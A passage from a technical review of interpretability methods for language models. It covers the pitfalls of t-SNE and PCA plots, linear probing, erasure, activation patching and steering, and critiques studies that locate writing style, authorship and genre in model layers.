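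Preparing the data can hide the property before t-SNE starts. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced their data to the 30 directions with the most variance, to save time and suppress noise. This step would mostly remove a style direction with little variance. Without scaling, a few outlier coordinates can also dominate the distances.

### Clusters that follow something else

A plot can also contain real clusters unrelated to the property in the legend. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) uses t-SNE to plot 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a 768-dimensional vector from a language model. The clusters corresponded to topics such as video games and mathematics, with smaller clusters for subtopics such as individual countries.

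The confounds that affect a probe can therefore also make a plot misleading. With the football and gardening columnists, colouring the points by author would seem to show two styles even if the points were clustered by topic. Similarly, clusters of essays on the same prompt can look like levels of quality, and the t-SNE plot in Chi and colleagues' study of essay scores needs to be checked for this confound.

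The simplest check is to recolour the same plot by prompt. If the prompts match the clusters as well as the grades do, the plot doesn't support one explanation over the other. A plot of essays on a single prompt is more informative, because differences between prompts can't produce its clusters.

### Comparing plots of different layers

Some papers show side-by-side t-SNE plots of several layers in which the classes seem to separate with depth. This comparison is unreliable because t-SNE fits each plot separately. De Bodt and colleagues explain that t-SNE positions the points without learning an explicit mapping from activations to the plane, and that different starting positions can lead to different results. The axes of two plots have no common meaning. Even with the same seed, t-SNE computes new widths σ(i) at each layer, so the same gap in two plots can correspond to different degrees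 of separation in the activations.

If layer 10 had the squared distances from the earlier example, 1 and 4, and layer 20 had 97 and 100, their t-SNE plots could be identical even though layer 10 separated the clusters far better. Comparing layers therefore requires a measure computed directly from the activations.

Such a measure can still mislead, as it did in Aiersilan (2026), *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. The study gave three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters true and false answers or statements from four datasets and recorded the activation at the last token. Linear probes distinguished true from false with an AUC of 0.904 to 1.000 at their best layers, mostly in the middle or later part of the models.

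Aiersilan also calculated a separation ratio at each layer, dividing the distance between the centres of the two classes by the average spread within them. He reports in the main text that this ratio levels off where the probes peak. But in an appendix plot of the layer with the highest ratio for each model and dataset, that layer is layer 0 in six of the twelve combinations. For Mistral-7B on the TruthfulQA dataset, for example, the linear probe did best at layer 16, while the ratio was highest at layer 0.

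At layer 0 the vector depends only on the last token, so it can't reflect whether the whole answer is true. Aiersilan attributes the high ratios to token identity, and the points for true and false answers overlap heavily in these plots. Small differences in how true and false answers end may be enough to produce such a ratio, especially if most answers end in the same token, which would make the spread small. Anyone who used the ratio to locate truthfulness would have picked the embedding layer in half of the cases.

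Aiersilan also shows a t-SNE plot of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 19, made with a perplexity of 30. The two classes form distinct clusters, and Aiersilan says the plot confirms that they are geometrically separate, but a t-SNE plot can't confirm that. The probes' AUC of about 0.92 on held-out answers is much better evidence, though it is probably a little high because the study selected the best layer by its score on the test answers, of which there were about 80 per dataset.

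### Principal components as axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids some of these problems. It finds the direction w₁ along which the activations vary most, then the direction w₂ along which they vary most among all directions at right angles to w₁. Each text's coordinates in the plot are w₁·x and w₂·x, where x is the text's activation minus the mean activation.

Because this projection is linear, a straight line that separates two classes in the plot corresponds to a linear boundary between the same texts in the original space. But classes that are linearly separable in the original space can still overlap in the plot, because PCA ignores the labels and can miss a property that accounts for little of the variance. In the Wikipedia vectors, the first two components contained only 6.6% of the variance, and a linear probe could have used any of the remaining 93.4%. Aiersilan's statement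 that PCA "mirrors what the linear probe sees" is therefore too strong, since PCA finds the directions of greatest variance and the probe is trained to find a direction that separates the classes.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, used principal components to look for style without labels. They gave a model 20 prompts, such as a request to describe a night market, and sampled 30 responses to each. Using the same prompt for all 30 helps limit differences in topic. They averaged the penultimate layer's activations over each response and kept the first two principal components for each prompt.

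To name a component, they added its direction to the activations while the model generated text, then subtracted it to produce a contrasting text. Another model, Llama-3-8B, described the main stylistic difference between the texts in one word, such as "formality". Eight annotators had separately listed the stylistic controls they would want for each prompt. A name counted as correct if its sentence-embedding similarity to one of these requests was at least 0.65.

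| Source of the components | Share of names that matched a request |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B activations | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat activations | 35.3% |
| Sentence embeddings of the responses | 38.4% |

The result for Qwen is well above the text-only baseline, whose components mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. But the 72.8% figure depends on a generous matching rule. Annotators named 3.9 controls per prompt on average, so each component had about 31 chances to match. A common word like "formality" might often match regardless of what the component represented. A comparison with randomly chosen style words would show how often this happens. In one Qwen run, precision was 62.5% at the same threshold, 80% at a threshold of 0.40, and 25% when the words had to match exactly.

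DeepSeek's leading components mainly reflected structure and formatting. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that style may lie in components with less variance, which they did not examine. The low score therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek represents style poorly. Similarly, a probe may succeed even when the colours in a t-SNE plot are mixed.

They acknowledge that they did not control for response length or formatting, so some of Qwen's apparent style components may partly reflect these too. They also tested only the penultimate layer, so their results can't show which layer style is easiest to read from.

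### What to show beside a plot

De Bodt and colleagues recommend using such plots to find hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means. However, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business frequently used two-dimensional projections both to explore data and to confirm conclusions.

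A single t-SNE plot is hard to assess because the reader can't tell how much it depends on the settings. Nearly all the studies that Jeon and colleagues reviewed failed to report the settings or the random seed. A grid of plots with perplexities of 5, 30 and 50, and three seeds for each, would reveal clusters that appear in only one version. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) provides two diagnostic scores for such plots, with code. Agreement across settings rules out some artefacts, but a cluster caused by topic will probably appear in every version.

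For that reason, the plots recoloured by properties such as prompt, topic, length and source belong beside the grid. A PCA plot of the same activations, labelled with the share of variance on each axis, gives a linear view for comparison.

The claim that a property is decodable should rest on a probe trained on the full activations and tested on held-out texts, with the baselines and controls described earlier. If the probe does well but the colours are mixed in the plot, the property is probably readable from directions that contribute little to the distances between activations. If the colours match the clusters but the probe fails on new prompts, the clusters probably reflect the prompts rather than the property.

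## Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe can pass every check described so far and still detect something the model never uses. Training doesn't push a network to delete harmless information, so a property may remain in the activations only because it was in the input. Testing whether the model uses the property requires an intervention, usually erasing the property, patching in activations from another run, or steering the model.

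### Information a network keeps without needing it

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 sentence pairs, the researchers kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

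They then probed both versions for tense, using new sentences in the past and present. For one LSTM, the probe was 82.9% accurate on the version trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% accurate on the version trained only on the past tense. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, but it still barely depended on whether tense had been useful in training. Subject and object number gave similar results.

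Ravichander and colleagues also used a simpler, artificial task to show that a probe can detect information a network doesn't need. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a *c* at a random later position, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained a *c*, though less well when the network's internal vectors were small. None of these networks was a transformer, but if spare capacity preserves irrelevant information, a language model with thousands of numbers per token should preserve much of it.

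### Erasing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it should harm the model's predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the directions that linear probes rely on. For a property with two classes and a probe with weights w, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

This probe now gives every text the same score, but a new probe may find the property in another direction. They therefore trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always choosing the most common class. With more than two classes, each round removes several directions.

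They erased six properties from the final layer of base BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Accuracy started at about 94% because the words were visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
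| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

There is good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information. Erasing it did far more damage than removing random directions, and BERT began to replace function words with content words, for example *and* with *rotate*. The evidence is weak for dependency labels, although Elazar and colleagues count them among the properties that matter for word prediction. Erasing the labels removed nearly the whole vector, and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the target word masked, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.7%.

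Even a clear drop in accuracy may come from losing something correlated with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels as extra input after the erasure and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels, so for these labels the erasure had removed other information too.

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but erasing them from the final layer did not hurt BERT's performance. With the target word masked, erasing phrase ends did the most damage at layer 6, and erasing phrase starts did the most at layers 5 and 7. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not in its final layer.

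The layer where a property matters can also be far from the layer where it is easiest to read. For masked words, erasing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers.

Later layers can recover information that a researcher erases. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information about visible words from one of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. These layers may have recovered the information from the surrounding words or from non-linear traces that the method leaves behind. A null result may therefore mean that the model doesn't use the property, used it before the erasure, or recovered it afterward.

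### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure, which works as follows for grammatical number:

1. Run the model on a clean text, *The letters from my aunt*, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted text, *The letter from my aunt*, but replace the activation at one place with the saved one.
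3. Measure how far the prediction moves from *was* towards *were*.

If s is a score for the output, such as the log-odds of *were* over *was*, the usual measure is

recovery = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

Suppose the score is 4 for the clean text, −4 for the corrupted one and 2 after patching. Recovery is then (2 + 4) / 8 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean prediction. When the clean and corrupted scores are close, the denominator is small and the measure becomes unstable.

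Patching can only locate properties that differ between the two texts. The texts above differ in *letter* and *letters*, so patching between them can trace that difference. It can't show where the model represents the mention of an aunt or the use of English, because both texts share these properties.

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give opposite results. If either of two heads can supply the plural on its own, corrupting one of them changes nothing, but restoring one is enough. If the model needs both heads, restoring one changes nothing, but corrupting one harms the behaviour. A null result from one test is therefore a reason to run the other.

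A positive result from denoising does not show that the patched layer computed the property. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a clean activation from layer 20 already contains the results of all earlier layers in the clean run. If a researcher replaces the states of all tokens at one layer, every later layer receives the same input as in the clean run. Recovery is then 1 whichever layer the researcher picks, so the experiment cannot show where the property is computed. Researchers therefore patch one token, head or MLP output at a time.

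Disabling a component can make it seem less important than it is, because other components may compensate. In some models, backup heads that normally contribute little take over when a researcher disables another head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the disabled head's effect, so the head seemed less than a third as important as it was.

Unnatural activations can cause the opposite error. If a researcher sets a head's output to zero, the model may fail even if the head carries nothing relevant, because no such vector occurred in training. Patched activations come from a real text, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer them, but combining activations from two runs may still produce a state that no text would. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of score and corruption method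 can change the conclusions, and gave tentative evidence that some corruptions make models behave abnormally.

### Steering

Steering adds a direction v to the activations, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The direction is often the difference between the mean activations of two classes, such as formal and informal texts, or the weights of a probe. Huang and colleagues steered a model's essay scores this way. (Other researchers have switched off neurons linked to literary style, which is a form of erasure.)

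If adding the formality direction makes the model write more formally, then later layers respond to that direction. They may still not use it in ordinary runs, as with Solinsky and Pakhomov's plural component. Adding any large vector may also change the output, so the experiment should include random vectors of the same length for comparison.

A null result may come from a poor choice of strength, and suitable strengths differ widely between models. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) used strengths (α) from 25 to 100 for Gemma 2 models and from 1 to 4 for Llama 3.1 models, which often repeated themselves or produced no text at the higher values.

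Later layers may also cancel the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a single layer along a probe's weights did not alter the model's behaviour. Probes on the following layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. When a range of layers was steered instead, the effect lasted to the output.

### Authorship in one encoder with several scoring rules

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, combined probing and patching to study authorship, a property close to style. They trained models to recognise passages from different academic papers by the same group of authors. All of the models started from ModernBERT-base, a recent BERT-style encoder with 23 layers by their count, and used the same data and training objective. They differed in how they compared two passages:

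- mean pooling averages the token vectors of each passage and measures the cosine similarity of the two averages;
- late interaction finds the most similar token in the other passage for each token of the first, and adds up these similarities;
- patch-level late interaction does the same with averages of two neighbouring tokens.

The rule made a large difference to Recall@20, the share of matching passages that appear in the top 20 search results. Recall@20 was 0.121 with mean pooling, 0.485 with late interaction and 0.497 with the patch-level version. E5, an off-the-shelf model with no training on authorship, reached 0.167 with mean pooling.

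To test whether some models had learned more about style than others, Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to predict features such as word length, punctuation, hedging and the frequency of function words. They used 10,000 passages for training and 2,000 for testing. At each layer, the scores were almost the same for all the models, including E5. Average word length was the easiest feature to predict, with an R² of 0.575 to 0.580 at the best layer. Authorship training had not made these features easier to predict, so differences in how well the probes predict them cannot explain the fourfold gap in retrieval.

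Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still differ in other information about style. Their probes also used the mean of the token vectors, so they could detect only features that survive averaging. If mean pooling performs badly because averaging destroys information, such as the order of function words, these probes would have missed it.

Next, they used patching to find where authorship information becomes usable. They built 148 triplets of passages of about 130 tokens, each with an anchor, a match by the same authors and a non-match. In 50 triplets, the non-match came from the anchor's field but shared no authors with it. In another 50, the non-match shared at least one author with the anchor. In the remaining 48, the match came from a different field and the non-match came from the anchor's field. They patched only the triplets that a model had ranked correctly, which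 left between 28 and 49 in each group.

They report running the non-match through the encoder, replacing its hidden states at one layer with those of the match, and continuing the run. They scored the result by rank recovery, the share of triplets in which the match still outranked the non-match, where chance is 0.5. Late interaction stayed below chance until about layer 15, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in layers 3 to 12. They defined the "consolidation point" as the first layer where rank recovery exceeded 0.75. This was layer 10 for mean pooling, 16 for late interaction and 15 for the patch-level version.

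Kulumba and colleagues had predicted this order from how training updates the token vectors. With mean pooling, every token receives an equally large update, and the model has to gather authorship information into a form that survives averaging. They expected this to happen early. With late interaction, they argue, only the best-matching tokens receive updates, so the model can keep refining individual tokens in later layers. Under their scoring formula, however, every token in the anchor has a best match and receives an update, so only tokens in the other passage can go without an update.

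The patching result has a more serious problem. If patching replaced the states of all tokens, the late-interaction model would end every patched run with exactly the vectors of the match, whichever layer was patched, so its curve should be flat. The passages in a triplet could differ by up to five tokens in length, but that is too little to explain a rise from below chance to 0.90. The mean-pooling model in this experiment also combined vectors from all layers. Patching it at the bottom would replace all of these vectors and patching it at the top would replace only one, so its recovery should fall with depth. Both reported curves rise.

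The paper says only that "hidden states" were replaced, without specifying whether this means all tokens or some, or the whole residual stream or one component of it. The formula for rank recovery adds to the confusion, because it compares patched scores for both passages, although the paper describes patching only the non-match. The layer numbers are therefore not usable evidence of where the encoder holds authorship information, and neither is the paper's account of how these locations shift during training, which relies on the same patching. The probing and retrieval results don't depend on patching. They show that a set of style features can be equally readable in models that differ greatly in how well they recognise authors.

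### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers often check a location by changing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that this check can fail. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to locate facts. For the prompt *The Space Needle is in the city of*, they added random noise to the vectors for *The Space Needle*, which lowered the probability of *Seattle* from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the clean activations at a few neighbouring layers. On average, the probability recovered most when they restored early-to-middle layers. ROME, an editing method, therefore changed the MLP weights in one of these layers to replace a fact with a false one.

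Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to see whether facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were easier to edit there, as they should be if editing works best where the model stores a fact. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

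These figures partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last and so left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance, and it explained the most when the edit used the same noisy prompts as the tracing.

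Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, whereas a successful edit shows that a change at that layer is effective but is no evidence that the model normally stores the fact there.

### The best layer to probe and the best layer to steer

Many researchers steer the layer where their probe scored highest, but recent studies disagree about how well this works. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) supports the practice, at least for multiple-choice questions. The paper chose layers by d′, which measures how far apart two classes lie relative to their spread. Across three models and several behaviours, steering the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the top three layers achieved 97%.

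*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared probing and steering in three models that process text, images and sound. The best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering always lay between 48% and 74%. The paper proposes that steering needs a layer where the property is already readable and enough layers remain to act on the change. This explains why the last layer can be good for probing but poor for steering. The explanation failed for one of the three models, where it predicted an early peak for steering but the actual peak came nine layers later.

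How well a layer's probe accuracy predicts the benefit of steering it can depend on the property and the model. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) steered speech-recognition models along directions for speakers' sex and age. For sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004, and the best layer was 9 for probing and 23 for steering. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layer was 13 for probing and 12 for steering.

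Some of this disagreement probably arises because many layers score almost equally well. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probe scores varied little from three eighths of the model's depth upwards. With so many layers nearly tied, the distance between the best probing layer and the best steering layer means little.

Li and Subramani report that steering becomes less effective in layers that compress their activations into few dimensions, even though probes stay accurate there. They measured compression by the share of principal components needed to explain most of the variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, this share fell sharply in the middle layers, where a few coordinates became extremely large. The largest values were around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

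To steer a word from one inflection to another, such as from *-ed* to *-ing*, they added a multiple of the difference between the two mean activations. However, they judged success by their own probe's prediction, not by the model's output. For a linear probe with weights w and class means m₁ and m₂, adding λ(m₁ − m₂) changes the score by

λ w·(m₁ − m₂)

which is positive for any probe that separates the means in the right order. The test therefore shows little about what the model does with the change. The link to compression is also doubtful. The only exception to effective steering that the main text names is DeBERTa-v3-Large, where effectiveness dropped suddenly at about 75% of the depth, but that model compresses its activations gradually.

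Cegin and colleagues measured an effect outside the model. They defined quality as the difference between human-written text and the same text after machine translation into another language and back. Linear probes detected this difference best in the middle-to-late layers, with accuracies of about 0.75 to 0.77 in three of the four models. They then steered the models towards the human-written side while generating training examples in 11 languages, and trained a small classifier on the results. The table shows the average gain in the classifier's F1 score, in points, over examples generated without steering:

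| Model | Steering at 21% of depth | At 48% | At 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.55 | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.29 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.70 | 2.88 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.53 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

Early steering had the largest average gain in every model, although the probes peaked later. The margins are small. Cegin and colleagues also report that early, middle and late steering improved the results in 97.7%, 95.5% and 93.2% of cases, but these are 43, 42 and 41 of the 44 combinations of model and language. When the prompts included human-written examples, early steering still had the largest average gain in three of the four models.

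However, the probe and the classifier may not measure the same thing. Early steering also tended to make the generated texts more varied, which can make them more useful as training data without improving the writing. A language model that judged the texts often rated the early-steered ones slightly lower for fluency and for matching the intended label and language. The study is good evidence that the best layer to probe isn't necessarily the most useful one to steer, but it doesn't show that writing quality is located in the early layers.

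### Syntax that is readable inside but missing from the output

A model can also answer a question wrongly although a probe finds the right answer in its activations. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied this with sentences like *John told Mary to leave* and *John promised Mary to leave*. Mary leaves in the first and John in the second. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer after *told* and the wrong one after *promised*. They wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type, and compared the models' answers with the best linear probe at any layer. For the 24 sentences of the *promised* type, two Qwen3 chat models gave these results:

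| Share correct | 0.6 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 0.250 | 0.792 |
| Choosing a paraphrase | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| Choosing with both option orders averaged | 0.500–0.646 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Best probe | 0.903 | 1.000 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who will leave but fail to use this information, and that the problem persists in the larger model. Their own controls weaken both claims. The smaller model's probe may only have recognised the verb, since its accuracy fell by at least 0.30 on verbs absent from its training data. It had probably learned that *promised* goes with the first noun. The larger model's probe passed this test, with accuracies of up to 0.944 on unseen verbs. But that model answered almost perfectly once they averaged over both orders of the options, so much of its apparent failure came from a preference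 for one position.

Steering the smaller model along the probe's direction corrected none of its 18 wrong answers at any strength, but patching had an effect. Lu and colleagues replaced the activations of the two nouns and the final verb with those from another sentence, and compared donor sentences that had the right answer with donors that had the wrong one. In two models without chat training, the benefit was largest at or near the probe's best layer. In the two chat models, it was largest ten layers later, at layer 26 instead of 16 in the smaller model and at layer 27 instead of 17 in the larger.

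Patching can work even when steering has no effect, because patching replaces whole vectors and steering only moves them along a single direction. The ten-layer shift is less certain. In the larger chat model, the benefit was similar from layer 22 to layer 27, so its peak is poorly defined. Lu and colleagues also patched only the probe's best layer and later ones, so they could not have found an earlier peak.

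## What is known about writing style

No behavioural test for writing style is as clear as verb agreement is for grammatical number, so researchers define style through the labels they give their texts. Some count surface habits such as word length and punctuation. Others ask which of two paraphrases is more formal, who wrote a passage, what genre it belongs to, or whether a person or a machine wrote it. These properties can vary separately. For example, the same person could have written both *My aunt's letters were pretty boring* and the more formal *The letters from my aunt were, on the whole, rather dull*.

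### Formality and complexity

In an early study, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, looked for complexity, formality and figurativeness in BERT, RoBERTa and their multilingual versions. They did not train a classifier. For each property they took seven pairs of expressions with roughly the same meaning, such as *help* and *assist* for complexity, and averaged the differences between their vectors:

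d = (1/7) Σ [v(complexᵢ) − v(simpleᵢ)]

The subtraction removes much of the shared meaning and leaves a direction, d, for complexity. A new text's score is the average cosine similarity between d and each of its words' vectors. The test was to pick the more complex (or formal, or figurative) of two texts with similar meanings. Topic is little help in this test because the meanings are similar, and most later studies lack this safeguard.

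They chose the model and layer on validation texts. Guessing would give about 50%:

| Property and texts | Word frequency | Fixed word vectors | Best single layer | Location of that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, words and phrases | 83.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 4 of 24, RoBERTa-large |
| Complexity, sentences | 51.0% | 60.0% | 76.5% | 1 of 12, multilingual BERT |
| Formality, words and phrases | 61.0% | 76.8% | 68.7% | 1 of 12, BERT-base |
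| Formality, sentences | 41.4% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 12 of 24, RoBERTa-large |
| Figurativeness, sentences | 49.7% | 54.3% | 72.9% | 14 of 24, BERT-large |

No single layer did better on formality than fixed word vectors, which ignore context. Averaging the layers of RoBERTa-large up to layer 23 raised the score on sentences to 86.7%, but word choice alone was enough to reach most of that score. Context helped much more with figurativeness, as one would expect, since *adhere* is literal in *adhere to the wall* and figurative in *adhere to the rules*.

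The table can't be used to rank the three properties by depth, because the best model changes from row to row. The best layer also depended on how Lyu and colleagues combined the words. When they used the highest-scoring word in each text instead of the average, the best layer for sentence complexity moved from the first layer of multilingual BERT to the last layer of RoBERTa-base. Standardising the vectors raised the score for word complexity from 86.2% to 90.4% but lowered the score for figurativeness from 72.9% to 68.3%.

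They did not test directions made from unrelated word pairs, which would show how well an arbitrary direction does. This comparison would be useful because each property has only seven pairs, especially as some of the pairs are odd. One formality pair treats *my gosh* as casual and *jesus* as formal.

### Authorship

In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut novels into chunks of 8 to 128 tokens and recorded the activation at the last token of each chunk. Their main model was Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. A linear probe could tell George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy when the chunks were long and the activations came from deep layers. It did much worse with short chunks or early layers. Three other models of 1 to 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did Qwen3-14B on novels by Melville and Austen.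 Sarfati and colleagues conclude that deep layers encode authorship, unlike early ones.

The choice of token alone could produce this profile. The chunks can end anywhere, even inside a word, and one published example ends in *Wh*. Like a final full stop, such a fragment carries no information about the preceding words at layer 0, so accuracy has to start low. The rise therefore doesn't show that recognising an author requires deep processing.

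The linear probe may not be detecting style. It still separated the two novels with 97% accuracy when all the tokens were shuffled, and with 92% accuracy when blocks of 32 tokens were kept intact. Vocabulary was evidently enough to tell the novels apart, and it includes the characters' names. Because the training and test chunks came from the same novels, a probe could learn that *Silas* indicates Eliot. Sarfati and colleagues do not report a classifier based on word counts, which would have shown how well such cues separate the novels.

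Sarfati and colleagues give three reasons to think that the probes detect style. The first comes from a small neural network trained to identify 13 books. It was right 75% of the time, and it confused books by the same author far more often than books by different authors. But the rate varied widely, from 6.6% for Melville's two novels to 45.6% for Hawthorne's. Melville's are about a whaling voyage and a family drama on land, while Hawthorne's are both set in Puritan or post-Puritan New England, so subject matter may explain part of the pattern. It can't explain all of it, since the network confused Mark Twain's two travel books only 13.3% of the time.

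The second reason is a control in which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each wrote new novels in a nineteenth-century style on the same six topics. Linear probes could separate the two models' writing, and the assigned topics can't explain why. But the models may still have used different character names more often, and the control doesn't show what separates Eliot from Woolf.

A probe trained to distinguish Flaubert from Hugo in French was 79% accurate on French text and 82% accurate on English translations of the same novels. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a geometrical relationship between styles that holds across languages. But it is at least as good evidence that the probe detects content, because translation replaces the French words and much of the syntax while keeping the characters, places and events.

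Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Flan-T5 XL, which has a separate encoder for input and decoder for output, to name the author of a sentence. They tested the models on sentences from novels left out of training, then altered those sentences to see which features the models relied on. Removing capital letters or punctuation lowered accuracy slightly. Masking proper nouns lowered it by 9.28% on average for Llama and 4.02% for Flan-T5. Masking very common words or shuffling word order lowered it the most. On shuffled sentences, Flan-T5 did worse than a classifier that only counts words.

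This result is compatible with the 97% accuracy on shuffled chunks because the two experiments used shuffling differently. Hicke and Mimno trained their models on normal sentences and shuffled only the test sentences, so the models may have failed partly because the input was unlike their training data. Their result shows that models trained on ordinary prose rely heavily on word order. Sarfati and colleagues apparently trained new probes on the shuffled text, and their result shows that enough information remains without word order to reach 97% accuracy.

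Common words like *the* and *of* have long been the standard evidence in authorship studies. Hicke and Mimno therefore also masked random words, as many in each sentence as there were common words. This lowered accuracy even more, by about 8% for Llama and 0.5% for Flan-T5. So rarer words were at least as useful to the models as common ones, which makes it harder to separate an author's style from the book's subject.

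Hicke and Mimno also looked inside Flan-T5 but did not compare layers. They averaged each word's vectors over the last four layers of the encoder, then compared each author's average vector for a word with the average over all authors. Authors closer to the general average were harder to identify (correlation −0.57). Hicke and Mimno take this as evidence that how an author uses a word in context matters. However, they counted the similarity as zero if an author never used a word, so the measure also reflects differences in vocabulary.

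Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Insights*, compared layers directly, though not with probes on a frozen model. They trained a six-layer version of RoBERTa to recognise texts by the same author, with a separate training objective at the embedding layer and each of the six layers. At test time they added up the similarities from all seven. The baseline, LUAR, used the same kind of transformer but only its last layer. The scores are the percentage of cases in which the right author was among the top eight candidates:

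| Training texts | Test texts | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 69.7 | 67.9 |
| Fan fiction | Fan fiction | 55.4 | 51.8 |
| Fan fiction | Reddit | 14.6 | 21.1 |
| Fan fiction | Amazon reviews | 37.1 | 56.7 |

Using all layers helped when the test texts came from a new source, but slightly hurt performance on familiar Reddit comments and fan fiction. Alshomary and colleagues then left out one layer at a time. In the model trained on fan fiction, removing any layer from 0 to 3 clearly lowered performance on the two new sources but raised it on other fan fiction. Layers 4 to 6 helped mainly on fan fiction. The models trained on Reddit and Amazon reviews showed a broadly similar but less clear division.

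They conclude that early layers capture features of style that carry over between domains, but topic could also explain the early layers' advantage. Changing the source prevents a model from using topics it learned in training, but an Amazon customer may still write several reviews of similar products. Early layers stay close to individual words, so they would detect this overlap well. Weighted word counts prepared on Reddit alone put the right Amazon reviewer in the top eight 43.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the model with all layers. A test in which different authors write about the same products would show how much of the early layers' advantage is due to style.

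*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for probing authorship. It uses linear probes on the last position of the prompt at every layer, and each of ten rounds holds out whole groups of texts, with each group drawn from one source. As a check, the procedure is repeated with labels shuffled within each source group. Comparisons between models use the layer two thirds of the way through each network. Fixing the depth in advance avoids the inflated score that comes from choosing the best layer after seeing the results, but such a comparison can't show which layer scores highest.

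### Genre

Genre can mean the form of a text or the kind of story it tells. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, studied genre as form in Mistral-7B. For one dataset, they had an instruction-tuned version of Mistral write texts from 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo cut these texts into chunks and labelled each one as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code, and people removed mislabelled chunks. The second dataset, CORE, contains web pages in eight categories, including news reports, opinion and personal blogs.

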